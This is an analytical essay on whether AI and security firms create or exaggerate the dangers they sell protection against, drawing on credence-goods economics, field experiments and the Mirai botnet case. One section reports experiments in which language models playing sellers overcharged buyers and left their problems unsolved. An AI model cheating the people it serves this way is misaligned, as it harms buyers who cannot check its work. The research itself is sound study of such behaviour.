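# Creating the Problem and Selling the Fix: Technology Markets and AI Safety Products

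## What the pattern is and what counts as an AI safety product

Some businesses sell protection against a danger they caused, made up or talked up. The best-known version is the protection racket, in which a gang charges a shopkeeper for protection from the gang itself. Milder versions appear where customers cannot easily check a threat. Critics now see one in the market for AI safety, where companies that build powerful AI models also warn about those models and sell ways of making them safer.

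In April 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made this accusation against Anthropic, a rival AI company. Anthropic had given a small group of business customers access to Claude Mythos, which it described as unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, software flaws that an attacker can use. On the podcast *Core Memory*, Altman called this fear-based marketing and imitated the sales pitch: "We have built a bomb", and then "We will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", provided that Anthropic picks you as a customer. According to the technology site Neowin's article *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, Altman granted that some safety concerns are legitimate but added that fear is probably the most effective way for a small group to justify keeping AI to itself.

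Altman and Anthropic compete for the same customers, so he has an interest in making this claim, just as Anthropic has an interest in how it describes Mythos. Altman has also given similar warnings. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

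None of that makes the bomb-shelter remark wrong, but the remark combines two complaints. If Mythos is as dangerous as Anthropic says, customers have good reason to be afraid, and "fear-based" is an odd criticism of the marketing. If it is much less dangerous, the protection Anthropic sells is overpriced.

### Racketeers and protectors

The sociologist Charles Tilly (1985) distinguished two senses of "protection" in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, an essay about European governments, which tax people and defend them in return. One sense is comforting (a sturdy roof, a large insurance policy) and the other is ominous (the local strongman who collects from merchants). Which sense fits depends on whether the threat is real and whether it comes from outside. A racketeer produces "both the danger and, at a price, the shield against it". A legitimate protector supplies a shield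 that people need and has little control over whether the danger appears. Tilly is readier to call a protector legitimate if the price is no higher than competitors charge. Tilly argued that many governments are racketeers by this standard, because the threats they guard against are imaginary or result from their own activities.

Tilly did not think the line was sharp. He noted that a mobster may be a brothel's best guarantee against the police, as the mobster claims. The essay is an extended analogy that Tilly said came with "no evidence worthy of the name", so it can provide categories for sellers but cannot show which sellers belong in them.

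The racketeer category also needs splitting. An imaginary threat is a different thing from a real one that the protector's own business creates. And a threat can be real but smaller than the protector says. Pulling these cases apart, and keeping Tilly's legitimate protector, gives four forms:

- A *fabricated danger* is a harm that the seller of the remedy causes on purpose or invents. A glazier breaks windows at night and calls round in the morning with a quote.
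- An *amplified danger* is a real harm whose size or likelihood the seller overstates. A pest controller finds one old termite hole and says the house will be down by spring.
- An *own-product danger* arises from the seller's main product, and the same seller offers a remedy. A carmaker charges extra for better brakes.
- An *outside danger* is a harm that the seller neither causes nor controls. A hardware shop sells lightning rods.

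One seller can fit two of these at once: the carmaker might also exaggerate how often cars crash.

Critics of the AI companies have made different kinds of charges, often without noticing. Taken literally, Altman's joke about a bomb about to fall on the customer describes extortion, but he did not allege that Anthropic planned to attack anyone. His charge is therefore one of own-product danger, with a suspicion of amplification. In a Fox News column, *Big Tech invented AI doomsday to duck real life problems*, Marcus (2026) alleged fabrication, saying that the industry invented the threat to draw attention away from social media addiction and biased algorithms. Ahmadzai (2026), in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?*, accused corporations of "orchestrating a panic" to bring about regulation that suits them. That could mean fabrication or amplification, and the corporations would gain a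 favourable law rather than sales of a safety product. Altman's and Marcus's charges conflict, because Altman's joke depends on the danger being real and Marcus claimed that the industry made it up.

### Why the form matters

Each charge needs different evidence. To show that a danger is fabricated, an accuser needs evidence of what the seller did, such as a witness who saw the glazier throw the brick, an internal message, or a program that reports infections on a clean computer. The natural remedy is the law of fraud and extortion. If the seller was the only source of the danger, the danger ends when the seller stops.

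Amplification is harder to establish. To show that a seller exaggerated a danger, someone with nothing to sell has to measure it and compare the result with what the seller said, taking into account what the seller knew at the time. A failed forecast is not enough, since honest people make those too. Customers are helped by a more accurate estimate of the danger, or a second opinion from someone who doesn't sell the protection. The right response may be to buy less protection, though the customer may still need some.

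The cause of an own-product danger is often not in dispute. Carmakers, for example, accept that their cars crash. People argue about whether the maker could have built the product more safely at a reasonable price, and whether it held back a fix in order to charge for it. Some of the harm may also fall on people who never bought the product, which economists call an externality. Customers have little reason to pay to prevent such harm. The usual remedies are therefore liability, safety standards and rules requiring basic protection to be included with the product. An outside danger raises none of these issues. Someone buying a lightning rod doesn't need to know where lightning comes from, only whether it is common enough to worry about and whether the rod works.

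A buyer who mistakes an amplified danger for a fabricated one will cancel protection against something real. If the danger comes from the seller's own product and the buyer thinks it comes from elsewhere, the buyer will pay the seller for both the product and the protection.

AI products are hard to sort this way because no single company controls the danger. Anthropic decides whether to release Mythos, but not what OpenAI or Google releases, or what happens to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If a criminal uses Claude to break into a bank, that is an own-product danger for Anthropic. If the criminal uses somebody else's model, it is an outside danger, and Anthropic's offer to help the bank looks more like the lightning rod. Even then, a company that advances the technology may have spurred its rivals on, which would make it responsible for part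 of the outside danger.

### What profit shows

Asking who makes money cannot replace this analysis, because sellers also profit from protecting people against real dangers, as sellers of fire extinguishers do. Tilly's essay gives an example from the economic historian Frederic Lane. A prince collects 75 megapounds in taxes for an army that holds off foreign enemies and keeps the subjects in line, but spends only 50 on it. Lane called the difference of 25 tribute. It suggests that the prince overcharges, but it is not evidence that the enemies are invented, since Lane's model assumes they exist.

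Lane's second calculation shows that customers can also profit from protection if their rivals get it on worse terms. If a merchant pays the prince 10 pounds while foreign competitors pay their own princes 15 for the same access to world markets, the merchant gains a 5-pound advantage, a "protection rent". This is relevant to the last part of Altman's joke, about Anthropic picking its customers. If the shelter works, the firms inside it gain an advantage over those outside, whatever the price.

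Profit affects how much a warning counts as evidence. Suppose a company would issue a warning nine times out of ten if a danger were real, and also nine times out of ten if it were not. Its warning carries no information, so a listener who thought the danger 20% likely beforehand should still think it 20% likely. If the company would warn only half as often when the danger was not real, the warning doubles the odds from 1:4 to 2:4, and 20% becomes about 33%. The warning doesn't lower the probability in either case, though people assume it does when they dismiss a danger because somebody is selling the cure. The same arithmetic applies to Altman, who had reason to criticize a competitor's product whether or not the criticism was fair.

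### What is for sale

An AI safety product, in the broad sense, is anything sold to reduce harm from AI. The sellers and buyers vary a good deal.

| Product | What it does | Typical sellers | Typical buyers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safer models | Refuse dangerous requests and behave more reliably | Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models | Businesses and individuals who want an AI model anyway |
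| Defensive uses of models | Find and fix weaknesses before attackers do | Frontier labs, security companies | Software makers, cloud providers, banks |
| Guardrails | Block harmful inputs to an AI system or harmful outputs from it | Specialist start-ups, larger security companies, labs | Companies that run chatbots or AI agents |
| Monitors | Watch what an AI system does and flag trouble | The same | The same |
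| Detectors | Estimate whether AI produced a text, image or voice | Software companies | Schools, publishers, banks |
| Identity checks | Confirm that a user is a person, or a particular person | Identity-verification companies | Banks, online platforms, employers |
| Testing and audits | Examine a system and report on it | Consultancies, standards bodies, specialist firms | AI developers, companies that use AI, governments |
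| Insurance | Pays out after some kinds of harm | Insurers | AI developers, companies that use AI |

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned a survey of some of these sellers, the companies that protect AI systems from attack with guardrails and model security. *AI and software cyber security market analysis* (2025) put the number active in the UK at 66. Only 14 of them specialised in this work, including Mindgard, a spin-out from Lancaster University, and Harmonic Security. The other 52 were broader security firms with an AI security line. The count left out companies that use AI to improve ordinary security products. Using AI to secure something else, as Mythos does, is a different business from securing an AI system. The researchers sorted companies partly by running a language model over their websites, and described the result as an initial estimate.

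Testing and auditing, which the UK government calls assurance, is a larger business. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that 524 companies added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, and projects more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down. The government wants this industry to grow, so the projection is partly promotional. Most of the 524 also do other work; earlier DSIT research found only 84 specialists based in the UK.

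Products also vary in what the customer gets. *Ensuring Trustworthy AI*, from the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, describes audits ranging from light advice to a check of a system's whole life cycle. The British Standards Institution sells a service that examines a client's algorithms, models and datasets. According to techUK, a trade association, buyers in defence and security want independent tests because they lack the skills in house and need to assess AI providers' claims. But they then have to trust the tester, and the UK government acknowledges that the quality of assurance firms' services is "currently unclear". Much of what the table lists fits the economic definition of credence goods, which are goods whose need or quality the buyer cannot judge even after buying them. The government plans to turn assurance into a recognised profession, and techUK's *One year on* (2026) records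 that a consortium led by BCS, the British professional body for computing, had taken on the work by September 2026.

Insurance may not be enough to cover the most severe AI incidents. In October 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that any single insurer, and potentially the whole industry, might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

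### Safety as a feature and safety as a trade

The most important division among these sellers is between labs that offer safety as a feature of their own models and separate firms that offer protection against other companies' models.

Anthropic is the obvious example of the first. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it, partly because they thought OpenAI put too much weight on commercial products. Amodei later told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between safety work and models that appeal to large customers, because "Businesses value trust and reliability". Safety is also part of what Anthropic offers investors. The opening pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file before selling shares to the American public, present its legal structure as consistent with a commitment to AI safety. Later, the filing reports concerns that advanced AI could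 pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also admits that Anthropic's safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have got around them, in passages quoted by ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such a filing, so these passages are poor evidence of how large the danger is, but they do show that Anthropic treats it as at least partly a danger from its own product.

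Fear of AI can both help and hurt a lab in this position. Worry about AI in general may send customers to the brand with a reputation for being careful, but if the worry grows too strong, customers buy no AI at all or governments step in.

A separate guardrail company has simpler incentives. It did not build the model and cannot make it safer at the source, so it is close to Tilly's legitimate protector. But it gains business whenever alarm rises and loses business if the labs fix the problem, so it has a motive to amplify that alarm. An auditor may have the opposite motive, because if the developer it examines is also its client, its next contract may depend on finding little danger. Independence from the lab therefore removes one conflict of interest but can create another.

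Defensive uses of models fall on both sides of the division. A lab that sells a model for finding flaws in a bank's software protects the bank against misuse of the lab's own models, against rivals' models, and against hackers who use no AI. Altman joked about these threats as if they were a single bomb.

### Four questions

The evidence about any such seller has to answer four questions:

1. *Control.* Who causes the danger, and could the seller stop it? For a lab, this includes what would happen if it withdrew its model and its competitors carried on.
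2. *Size.* How likely is the harm and how bad would it be, measured by somebody other than the seller?
3. *Effectiveness.* How much does the product reduce the harm, compared with going without it or buying something cheaper?
4. *Gain.* What does the seller get out of other people's fear? Sales are one answer, and investment, friendlier regulation and a distraction from other complaints are others.

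Altman's remark touches on all four questions. In it, Anthropic has built a bomb that is about to fall and is selling a shelter, which may or may not hold, for $100 million. Answering one question leaves the others open. A company could control a large danger and get rich selling a product that works, while another could sincerely warn of a danger it doesn't control and sell something useless. AI companies, their rivals and their critics all have a stake in the answers. Their statements can show what they claim and sometimes what they concede, but independent evidence has to come from people who neither sell the products nor compete with those who do.

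## Economic theory and field experiments on sellers who diagnose the problem

A car owner asks a mechanic about a strange noise, and the same mechanic diagnoses the problem and sells the repair. If the bill lists a new part, the owner often can't tell whether the car needed it or whether the mechanic fitted it. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni coined the term "credence goods" for such purchases in 1973. They added it to Phillip Nelson's classification, which covered goods that buyers can judge before paying, such as a chair, and goods they can judge only by using, such as a restaurant meal.

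*The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck et al., distinguishes two ways economists use the term "credence good." In one, buyers don't know what they need but can tell whether what they bought worked, as when a car runs again after a repair. In the other, buyers know what they want but can't tell whether they got it, as when they buy tuna that is supposed to have been caught without harming dolphins. A company buying protection against hackers usually has both problems, because it doesn't know how much protection it needs and, if no attack follows, can't tell whether the protection helped prevent one.

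### Three ways to cheat

Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe three ways sellers of credence goods can cheat. *Undertreatment* is doing a cheap repair that doesn't solve the customer's problem. *Overtreatment* is doing an expensive repair when a cheap one would have worked. *Overcharging* is doing the cheap repair the customer needs but billing for the expensive one. Overcharging wastes nothing at first, since it only moves money from customer to seller, but customers who have been overcharged a few times may put off the next repair or check-up.

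How a dishonest seller cheats depends on what the customer can check. If a garage gets paid only when the car runs afterwards, which is a form of *liability*, it gains nothing from undertreatment. It will overcharge instead, making the minor repair the car needs and billing for a major one, because doing the major repair would cost more and bring in the same money. If the customer also asks for the old part back, the repair becomes *verifiable*, and the garage can't bill for work it didn't do. But if it earns more on major repairs than on minor ones, it will replace parts that were fine. Only a customer who can tell that the old part was sound is protected from this.

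Separating diagnosis from treatment removes the motive to recommend unnecessary treatment. A doctor who doesn't sell medicines earns nothing extra by prescribing more of them, which is one reason for keeping doctors and pharmacies separate. Separation works less well when finding the fault is most of the work of fixing it. If a mechanic has to take an engine apart to find the fault, a customer who has a different garage do the repair pays for the dismantling twice.

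Economists study these rules with a game. Erlei and Meub (2026) give a numerical version in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*. Half the buyers have a small problem and half have a big one, and only the seller can tell which. Solving either is worth 10 to the buyer. The cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while the expensive one costs 6 and solves both. A buyer who buys nothing gets 1.6. With no rules, a selfish seller gives everyone the cheap treatment and charges the price of the expensive one. Buyers foresee this, and competition pushes the price down to 3, so the seller makes 1 on each sale. The treatment works half the time, so it is worth 5 to the buyer on average, leaving a gain of 5 − 3 = 2.

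If the law obliges sellers to solve the problem, the price settles at 5. The seller makes 3 on small problems and loses 1 on big ones, which again averages 1, but the buyer now gets 10 − 5 = 5. Verifiability can produce the same gains if the seller posts prices of 3 and 7. The seller then makes 1 on either treatment and has no reason to misreport the problem. Buyers who understand this will avoid sellers who earn more on one treatment than on the other. In theory, either rule doubles the combined gain of buyer and seller from 3 to 6.

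### Taxis, computers and teeth

Older evidence of cheating tends to be indirect. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This may be because doctors recognise needless surgery when a colleague proposes it, but they may also be healthier or more afraid of operations. In a field experiment, by contrast, the researchers know what the customer needs because they chose the customer and often the fault.

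*Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) briefly describes a field experiment with taxis in Athens. Five undercover passengers took 348 rides on 16 routes, working in groups of three. In each group, one passenger named the destination in Greek, as a local would. Another also spoke Greek but mentioned not knowing the city and asked whether the driver knew the way. The third said the same thing in English, which suggested not knowing Greek fare rules either. Drivers hardly ever took the passengers who seemed local on detours. Detours for the other two were about twice as long on average.

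About one foreigner in five paid more than the correct fare for the distance driven, compared with around 5% of both local and out-of-town Greeks. Most drivers were honest, but those who cheated did so on whatever the passenger seemed unable to check. Out-of-town Greeks were taken on longer routes but usually charged the correct rate, while foreigners were exposed to both kinds of cheating. The published paper, *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), estimates that not knowing the tariff raised the chance of being overcharged by about fifteen percentage points, and finds no effect of how rich the passenger looked.

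Rudolf Kerschbamer, Daniel Neururer and Matthias Sutter (2016) tested whether computer repair shops charge more when customers say they have insurance. As Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016) describes, they sent undercover customers to 61 Austrian shops with the same script and the same planted fault, a bad memory module. Half of the customers mentioned that they had insurance for the repair. The average bill rose by more than 80%, from about €70 without insurance to over €126 with it, mainly because the shops fitted unnecessary parts and billed for too many hours. The researchers then asked 15 repair shops why insured customers might pay more, and most chose the explanation that these customers worry less about cost because somebody else is paying.

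Taxi drivers respond in the same way to passengers who can claim the fare back. In *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, passengers who said their employer would reimburse them were about 13% more likely to be overcharged. Managers who choose corporate security products likewise spend their company's money.

Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel (2020) applied the method to dentistry in *Health services as credence goods*. They sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists, and more than a quarter of the visits ended with a recommendation to treat. Some of these recommendations may have been honest, since dentists can sincerely disagree about a tooth. But dentists with spare capacity recommended unnecessary treatment more often, though how busy a dentist is should not affect the diagnosis.

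Customers are often advised to get a second opinion. *On the value of second opinions* (Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2021) reports another computer-repair experiment, in which customers told the shop that they already had one. The shops were no more likely to repair the machine successfully, and on average they charged no less. The paper also describes a variant of the dental experiment in which the patient mentioned having asked for free advice online but not yet received a reply. The dentists recommended slightly less unnecessary treatment, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. These experiments tested only whether mentioning a second opinion makes the seller behave better. A second opinion may still help a customer who doesn't mention it and turns down a bad offer.

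Public ratings seem to help more. *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* reports another experiment with repair shops, which compared customers who used websites to diagnose the fault themselves with customers who used ratings. According to a summary in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), the ratings improved outcomes and self-diagnosis did not. Later customers can learn from ratings because earlier customers could at least see whether their computer worked again.

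### Language models as sellers

Some companies now use language models to diagnose problems. Erlei compared human sellers with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a one-shot version of the game, with real buyers and real money. The human sellers were more honest than the theory predicts. Only 15–20% overcharged, and roughly 30% tried to cheat at least one of their buyers. Erlei gave the model the sole objective of maximising the seller's income, and in the game without rules it gave every buyer the cheap treatment at the expensive price.

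Buyers knew which kind of seller they faced and were warier of the model. Without rules, 66% bought when the seller was human, compared with 44% to 50% when it was the model, depending on its data. The market achieved 61% of the possible gains with human sellers and 37–38% with the model. But the model's owners earned more than the human sellers did, so a seller who cared only about income would have a reason to switch to the model. Under liability, these differences in trade and efficiency disappeared. Nearly four-fifths of buyers bought from either kind of seller, and the market achieved about 84% of the possible gains.

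Erlei and Meub later had copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play both buyers and sellers. Even when given no objective, the sellers always tried to cheat in a one-shot game without rules. Adding one sentence that told them to care about either fairness or the total payoff removed most of the cheating. When the same players met for 16 rounds, prices fell and buyers entered the market. They kept buying even though the sellers meant to undertreat nearly all of the big problems, because they looked at the price and ignored what the seller stood to gain from each treatment. In an earlier laboratory experiment with people under the same conditions, the undertreatment rate was 73%.

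The prompt may account for part of this. It told the model to find a strategy for the game and, where there was no liability, reminded it that it had no legal obligation to solve the buyer's problem, which is closer to inviting the model to leave the problem unsolved than to a neutral instruction. Both models also have successors. Still, the experiments show how much a seller's hidden instructions matter. When Erlei let human sellers hand the work to a model and choose its objective, the market did better than one with only human sellers, but only when buyers could see that objective.

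### What changes when the product is security

Several of these findings should hold for security products. Sellers who diagnose the problem are tempted to cheat in any trade, and they cheat more when the customer is visibly ignorant or somebody else is paying, though many stay honest. Liability also seems to work in security. *The Economics of Information Security*, by Anderson and Moore, compares American banks, which generally had to refund customers who disputed a card transaction, with British banks, which could generally avoid refunds by saying that their systems were secure and the customer must be mistaken or lying. The British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to carelessness among staff who knew that nobody would take the complaints seriously. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

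Other features of the experiments fit security less well. An Athens taxi driver knows the way, and the Austrian researchers had planted the faulty memory module themselves, so they knew exactly which parts and how many hours the repair required. The customer could switch the computer on and see whether it worked. A company that buys a guardrail for its chatbot and then detects no breaches for a year has learned very little about whether the guardrail works, because attackers may not have tried, or may have got in unnoticed. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's theory, competition keeps sellers honest only if, among other conditions, buyers can verify the treatment or hold the seller liable for the result. A buyer of security can often verify that the seller installed something, but it is harder to verify that it was the right thing, and a contract that holds the seller liable has to settle whose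 fault a breach was.

None of these experiments involved a seller who had caused the problem, either. They are relevant to amplified dangers, where the seller overstates what a customer needs. With own-product dangers, the seller first chooses whether to repair the product at all.

### Lemons and silver bullets

The two main economic accounts of security markets differ on whether the seller knows how good the product is. George Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" is about used cars. Suppose that half the cars are good and worth 10,000, half are bad ones, or lemons, worth 4,000, and only the owners know which kind they have. A buyer will pay at most the average, 7,000. At that price the owners of good cars keep them, so only lemons remain, and the price drops to 4,000. Buyers who would have paid 10,000 for a good car can't get one. Akerlof predicted that guarantees, brand names and certification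 would emerge to repair such markets.

Anderson and Moore apply this to software. Most users can't tell which programs are vulnerable, so a developer earns nothing from spending money to make a program safer. The race to dominate a market makes this worse, because a company that wants other firms to write applications for its platform avoids imposing security requirements on them and starts with too little protection. Once dominant, it may add more security than users need, designed to make it hard for them to leave. Certification doesn't always help. Anderson and Moore mention schemes in which approved products were less secure than random ones.

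Anderson and Moore also discuss firms that buy newly found software flaws. Two companies, iDefense and Tipping Point, told their paying customers and the software's maker about each flaw at the same time, so that the customers could protect themselves before everyone else. Such a firm has an incentive to leak flaws to attackers, because attacks on firms that hadn't subscribed would make its subscription more valuable. It would then be creating the danger it sold protection against. Anderson and Moore raise this as a fault in the business model and do not accuse either company of doing it.

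Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, rejects the comparison with lemons altogether. That buyers of security lack information doesn't mean that sellers have it. Grigg begins with a formula for what a security product is worth. If an attack would cost C and has probability p, the expected loss is Cp. If the product cuts the cost of an attack by a fraction S and its probability by a fraction s, then

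benefit = Cp × (S + s − sS).

If an attack would cost 10,000 and has a 1% chance of happening, the expected loss is 100. A product that halves the probability and reduces the damage by a fifth is worth 100 × (0.2 + 0.5 − 0.1) = 60. Any company could do this calculation, but nobody knows S or s, and often nobody knows p.

Grigg's example is a burglar alarm. The owner can check that it beeps, but not that it prevents burglaries. Hiring a burglar to test it would reveal little, because a real burglar looks for whatever the test missed and changes methods when alarms become common. The seller faces the same obstacles as the buyer, and Grigg concludes that both rely on signals and imitation instead. Companies copy one another's "best practices", largely because a manager who bought what everyone else bought is easier to defend after a disaster. Grigg quotes Anderson's remark that managers often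 buy big-name suppliers' products knowing they are second-rate or even defective, because doing so makes the managers less likely to lose their jobs when things go wrong.

Grigg's evidence for this is thin. It consists of contracts that disclaim fitness for any purpose and quotations from security experts, and Grigg admits relying on anecdote. A seller who had tested the product privately and disliked the result would write the same disclaimer. But Anderson and Moore accept much of the point, writing that security is in some cases "even worse than a lemons market" because the vendor doesn't know how secure its own software is.

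The two accounts call for different remedies. In a market for lemons, the seller of a good product can offer a warranty, which costs little because the product seldom fails, while the seller of a bad one can't afford to match it. The buyer can also demand the seller's test results. In a silver bullet market, there may be nothing to disclose, and no seller can price a warranty. A seller's honesty also protects the buyer less, because an honest seller can unknowingly exaggerate a danger and sell a useless remedy. AI safety products probably include both kinds of case. A company that sells a filter can measure how many known attacks it blocks, and may keep an embarrassing figure to itself. But neither the buyer nor the company can tell how well the filter will block attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

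### Warnings that a quiet year cannot refute

Even when the predicted attacks never come, customers often can't tell whether they can safely stop paying for protection. Herley (2016), who worked at Microsoft Research, explains why in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. Although a successful attack proves that a system was insecure, no observation proves that a system is secure, because an attack could still come tomorrow.

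To refute the claim that nobody is safe without some measure X, a critic has to find someone who is safe without X. Many people have had no trouble without X so far, but the critic can't show that any of them is safe, since safety includes the future. Herley had used a six-letter, lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't refute the claim that such passwords are insecure. The claim could be refuted only if it included a deadline, such as that someone will guess the password by next June.

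The opposite claim, that X is enough to keep a system safe, is easy to test, because one successful attack on a system with X refutes it. Herley argues that security advice therefore accumulates. A new attack, or even speculation about one, can justify adding a measure, but no observation can justify dropping one. A company's list of precautions grows, and the company can't find out which are useless. Formal proofs have the same problem because they rest on assumptions about attackers. If a proof wrongly assumes that attackers can't do something, a successful attack will expose the error, but no event will ever expose a wrong assumption that they can.

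This suits sellers of protection very well, including sincere ones. But the argument doesn't show that warnings are false, or that a company without X is safe. Buyers can use it to decide what kind of warning to ask for. Suppose a vendor says that 5% of firms without its product will suffer a breach within a year. About 50 of every 1,000 such firms should then be breached. If a thorough count finds 10, the vendor was wrong, at least about those firms in that year. A warning that AI will some day bring down a bank can't be checked this way, because it gives no rate or deadline.

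### When a flaw is worth keeping

A vendor that fully understands a danger and is honest about it may still earn more by selling protection than by removing the danger. In a hypothetical example, a vendor has 1,000 customers, and a flaw in its product exposes each of them to an expected loss of 100. The vendor could repair the flaw for 10,000, which would save customers 100,000 in expected losses. Or it could leave the flaw and sell an add-on that removes the loss for whoever buys it. If the add-on costs nothing to deliver and half of the customers buy it at 60, it brings in 30,000. The repair would cost 10,000 and bring in nothing, so the vendor is 40,000 better off leaving the flaw.

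The customers do much worse. Half of them pay 60 each, or 30,000 in total, and the other half lose 50,000, so the flaw costs them 80,000. Nobody has lied. The danger is real, the add-on works, and it costs less than the loss it prevents. A customer who asked only whether the add-on was worth its price would correctly conclude that it was.

| | Repair the flaw | Leave it and sell the add-on |
| --- | --- | --- |
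| Vendor, if it owes customers nothing | −10,000 | +30,000 |
| Vendor, if it must pay the unprotected half's losses | −10,000 | −20,000 |
| Customers | 0 | −80,000 |

If the vendor must pay the losses of the unprotected half, its 30,000 of income becomes a loss of 20,000, which is 10,000 more than the repair would cost. Partial liability might not be enough, since in this example the vendor keeps the flaw unless it has to cover more than 80% of those losses. Full liability would also undermine demand for the add-on, because customers who expect compensation have no reason to pay 60 for protection. If nobody bought it, the vendor would owe 100,000.

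Losing customers can have the same effect. Suppose the vendor earns a margin of 200 on each customer, plus an average of 30 from the add-on (60 from half of them). Each customer lost to the flaw then costs the vendor 230. Leaving the flaw was worth 40,000, so the repair becomes the better choice once the flaw drives away more than about 174 customers, or about 17%. Customers will leave over the flaw only if they have a rival to go to and know that the flaw exists and which vendor is responsible for it.

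The vendor could also repair the flaw and raise the price. The repair saves each customer 100. If customers stayed, a price increase of just over 40 would leave them better off and earn the vendor more than the add-on does, even after the cost of the repair. But this runs into the lemons problem, because customers can't see that the repaired product is safer, and a competitor can claim the same about an unrepaired one. An add-on is easier to sell because it has a name and its own line on the invoice.

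Any company that sells both a product and protection for it has this incentive, and Microsoft, with its large security business, is an obvious case. But the incentive doesn't prove that the company acted on it. The example suggests that an accuser would also have to show that the company withheld a complete repair it knew would cost less than the harm. The vendor in the example knows of one that costs a tenth of the harm. If the repair cost 200,000 instead, selling the add-on would be a reasonable response to a flaw that isn't worth removing. AI models also pose some dangers that no developer knows how to remove at any price, and a developer who sells a partial safeguard against one of these isn't withholding a repair.

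### Creating the demand

So far the customers have known their expected loss. Suppose instead that the true expected loss is 30 and the vendor persuades them that it is 100. Each customer who buys the add-on at 60 is 30 worse off than with no protection, and 500 buyers lose 15,000 in total. By exaggerating the danger, the vendor has created demand that would not otherwise exist and that lasts only as long as the customers believe the claim.

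In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that producers in rich economies use advertising and salesmanship to create many of the wants that their goods then satisfy. He called this the dependence effect. He imagined a man assailed every morning by demons that give him a passion for silk shirts or kitchenware. People would have good reason to applaud whoever supplied the shirts. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy them only stirred them up further, he might wonder whether the answer was more goods or fewer demons. Galbraith held that the usual defence of production, that it satisfies urgent wants, fails when production also creates those wants.

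Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*. He accepted that people learn almost all their wants from others, apart from food, shelter and sex. Nobody would want to read novels if nobody wrote them, but it doesn't follow that literature is worthless. He also denied that a producer can determine what people want, because each one competes for attention with all the others and with everything else that shapes a person's taste.

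Hayek is surely right about novels, and his reply also applies to some sellers of safety. Households had no desire for smoke alarms before somebody made one, yet the alarms are useful. But wanting protection, unlike wanting a novel, rests on a belief about the world, and that belief can be mistaken. If a fire is very unlikely, a customer who buys protection against it has wasted the money, no matter who suggested the danger. Hayek's point about competition is also weaker here. Novelists influence readers in different directions, whereas rival sellers of protection all benefit if customers are more afraid. They compete over whose product customers buy, but have little reason to contradict one another about the danger.

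A seller can also profit from fear without selling protection, if the fear leads to a law. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described how in a 1983 article. Baptists in the American South campaigned on moral grounds for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, liked the same laws because they shut down legal competitors for the day. The bootleggers didn't need to argue for the laws in public, because the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Yandle thought lasting regulation often has both kinds of supporter.

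Safety rules lend themselves to this because much of their cost is fixed. If the law requires tests that cost 10 million a year, a company with revenue of 1 billion spends 1% of it on them, while a start-up with revenue of 10 million has to close. The large company may welcome the rule despite the cost, since it loses a competitor. Critics accuse the leading AI labs of this, and see them as Baptist and bootlegger at once. Yandle's theory explains who will support a rule but not whether the rule is good, since the bootleggers' profits from the ban on Sunday sales had no bearing on how much harm Sunday drinking did.

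## Court records of security sellers who made or invented the threat

American courts and regulators have handled several cases in which people and companies in computer security were accused of causing or inventing the kind of threat they were paid to protect against. A guilty plea covers only the acts charged, and companies often settle without admitting anything, so it matters which allegations in each case were proved.

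### Mirai and ProTraf

Paras Jha and Josiah White founded ProTraf Solutions, which sold protection against distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send so much traffic to a website that real visitors can't get through. In the summer and autumn of 2016, they and Dalton Norman built Mirai, a program that took over internet-connected cameras, routers and video recorders. These devices formed a botnet, a network of machines that attackers control without the owners' knowledge.

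According to KrebsOnSecurity (2017), the site of security journalist Brian Krebs, Jha and White flooded organisations with traffic, then either demanded money to stop or offered to sell them services that could supposedly fend off the attacks.

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) traced Mirai's growth to a peak of 600,000 infected devices, but Mirai's creators probably never controlled that many. eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* reports that the study found 200,000 to 300,000 infections at the end of September 2016 and 600,000 only at the end of November. By then Jha had posted the code on a criminal forum, and rival groups were running their own versions.

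Mirai's attack on Krebs's own site helped expose the men behind the botnet. In September 2016 it hit the site with nearly twice as much traffic as Akamai, which was protecting the site for free, had ever seen. Akamai dropped the site after a few days because the attack was starting to affect paying customers. Krebs spent four months looking for the culprits and named Jha and White in January 2017. That December all three men pleaded guilty to conspiracy over the botnet, and Jha also admitted a long series of attacks on Rutgers University, where he had been a student.

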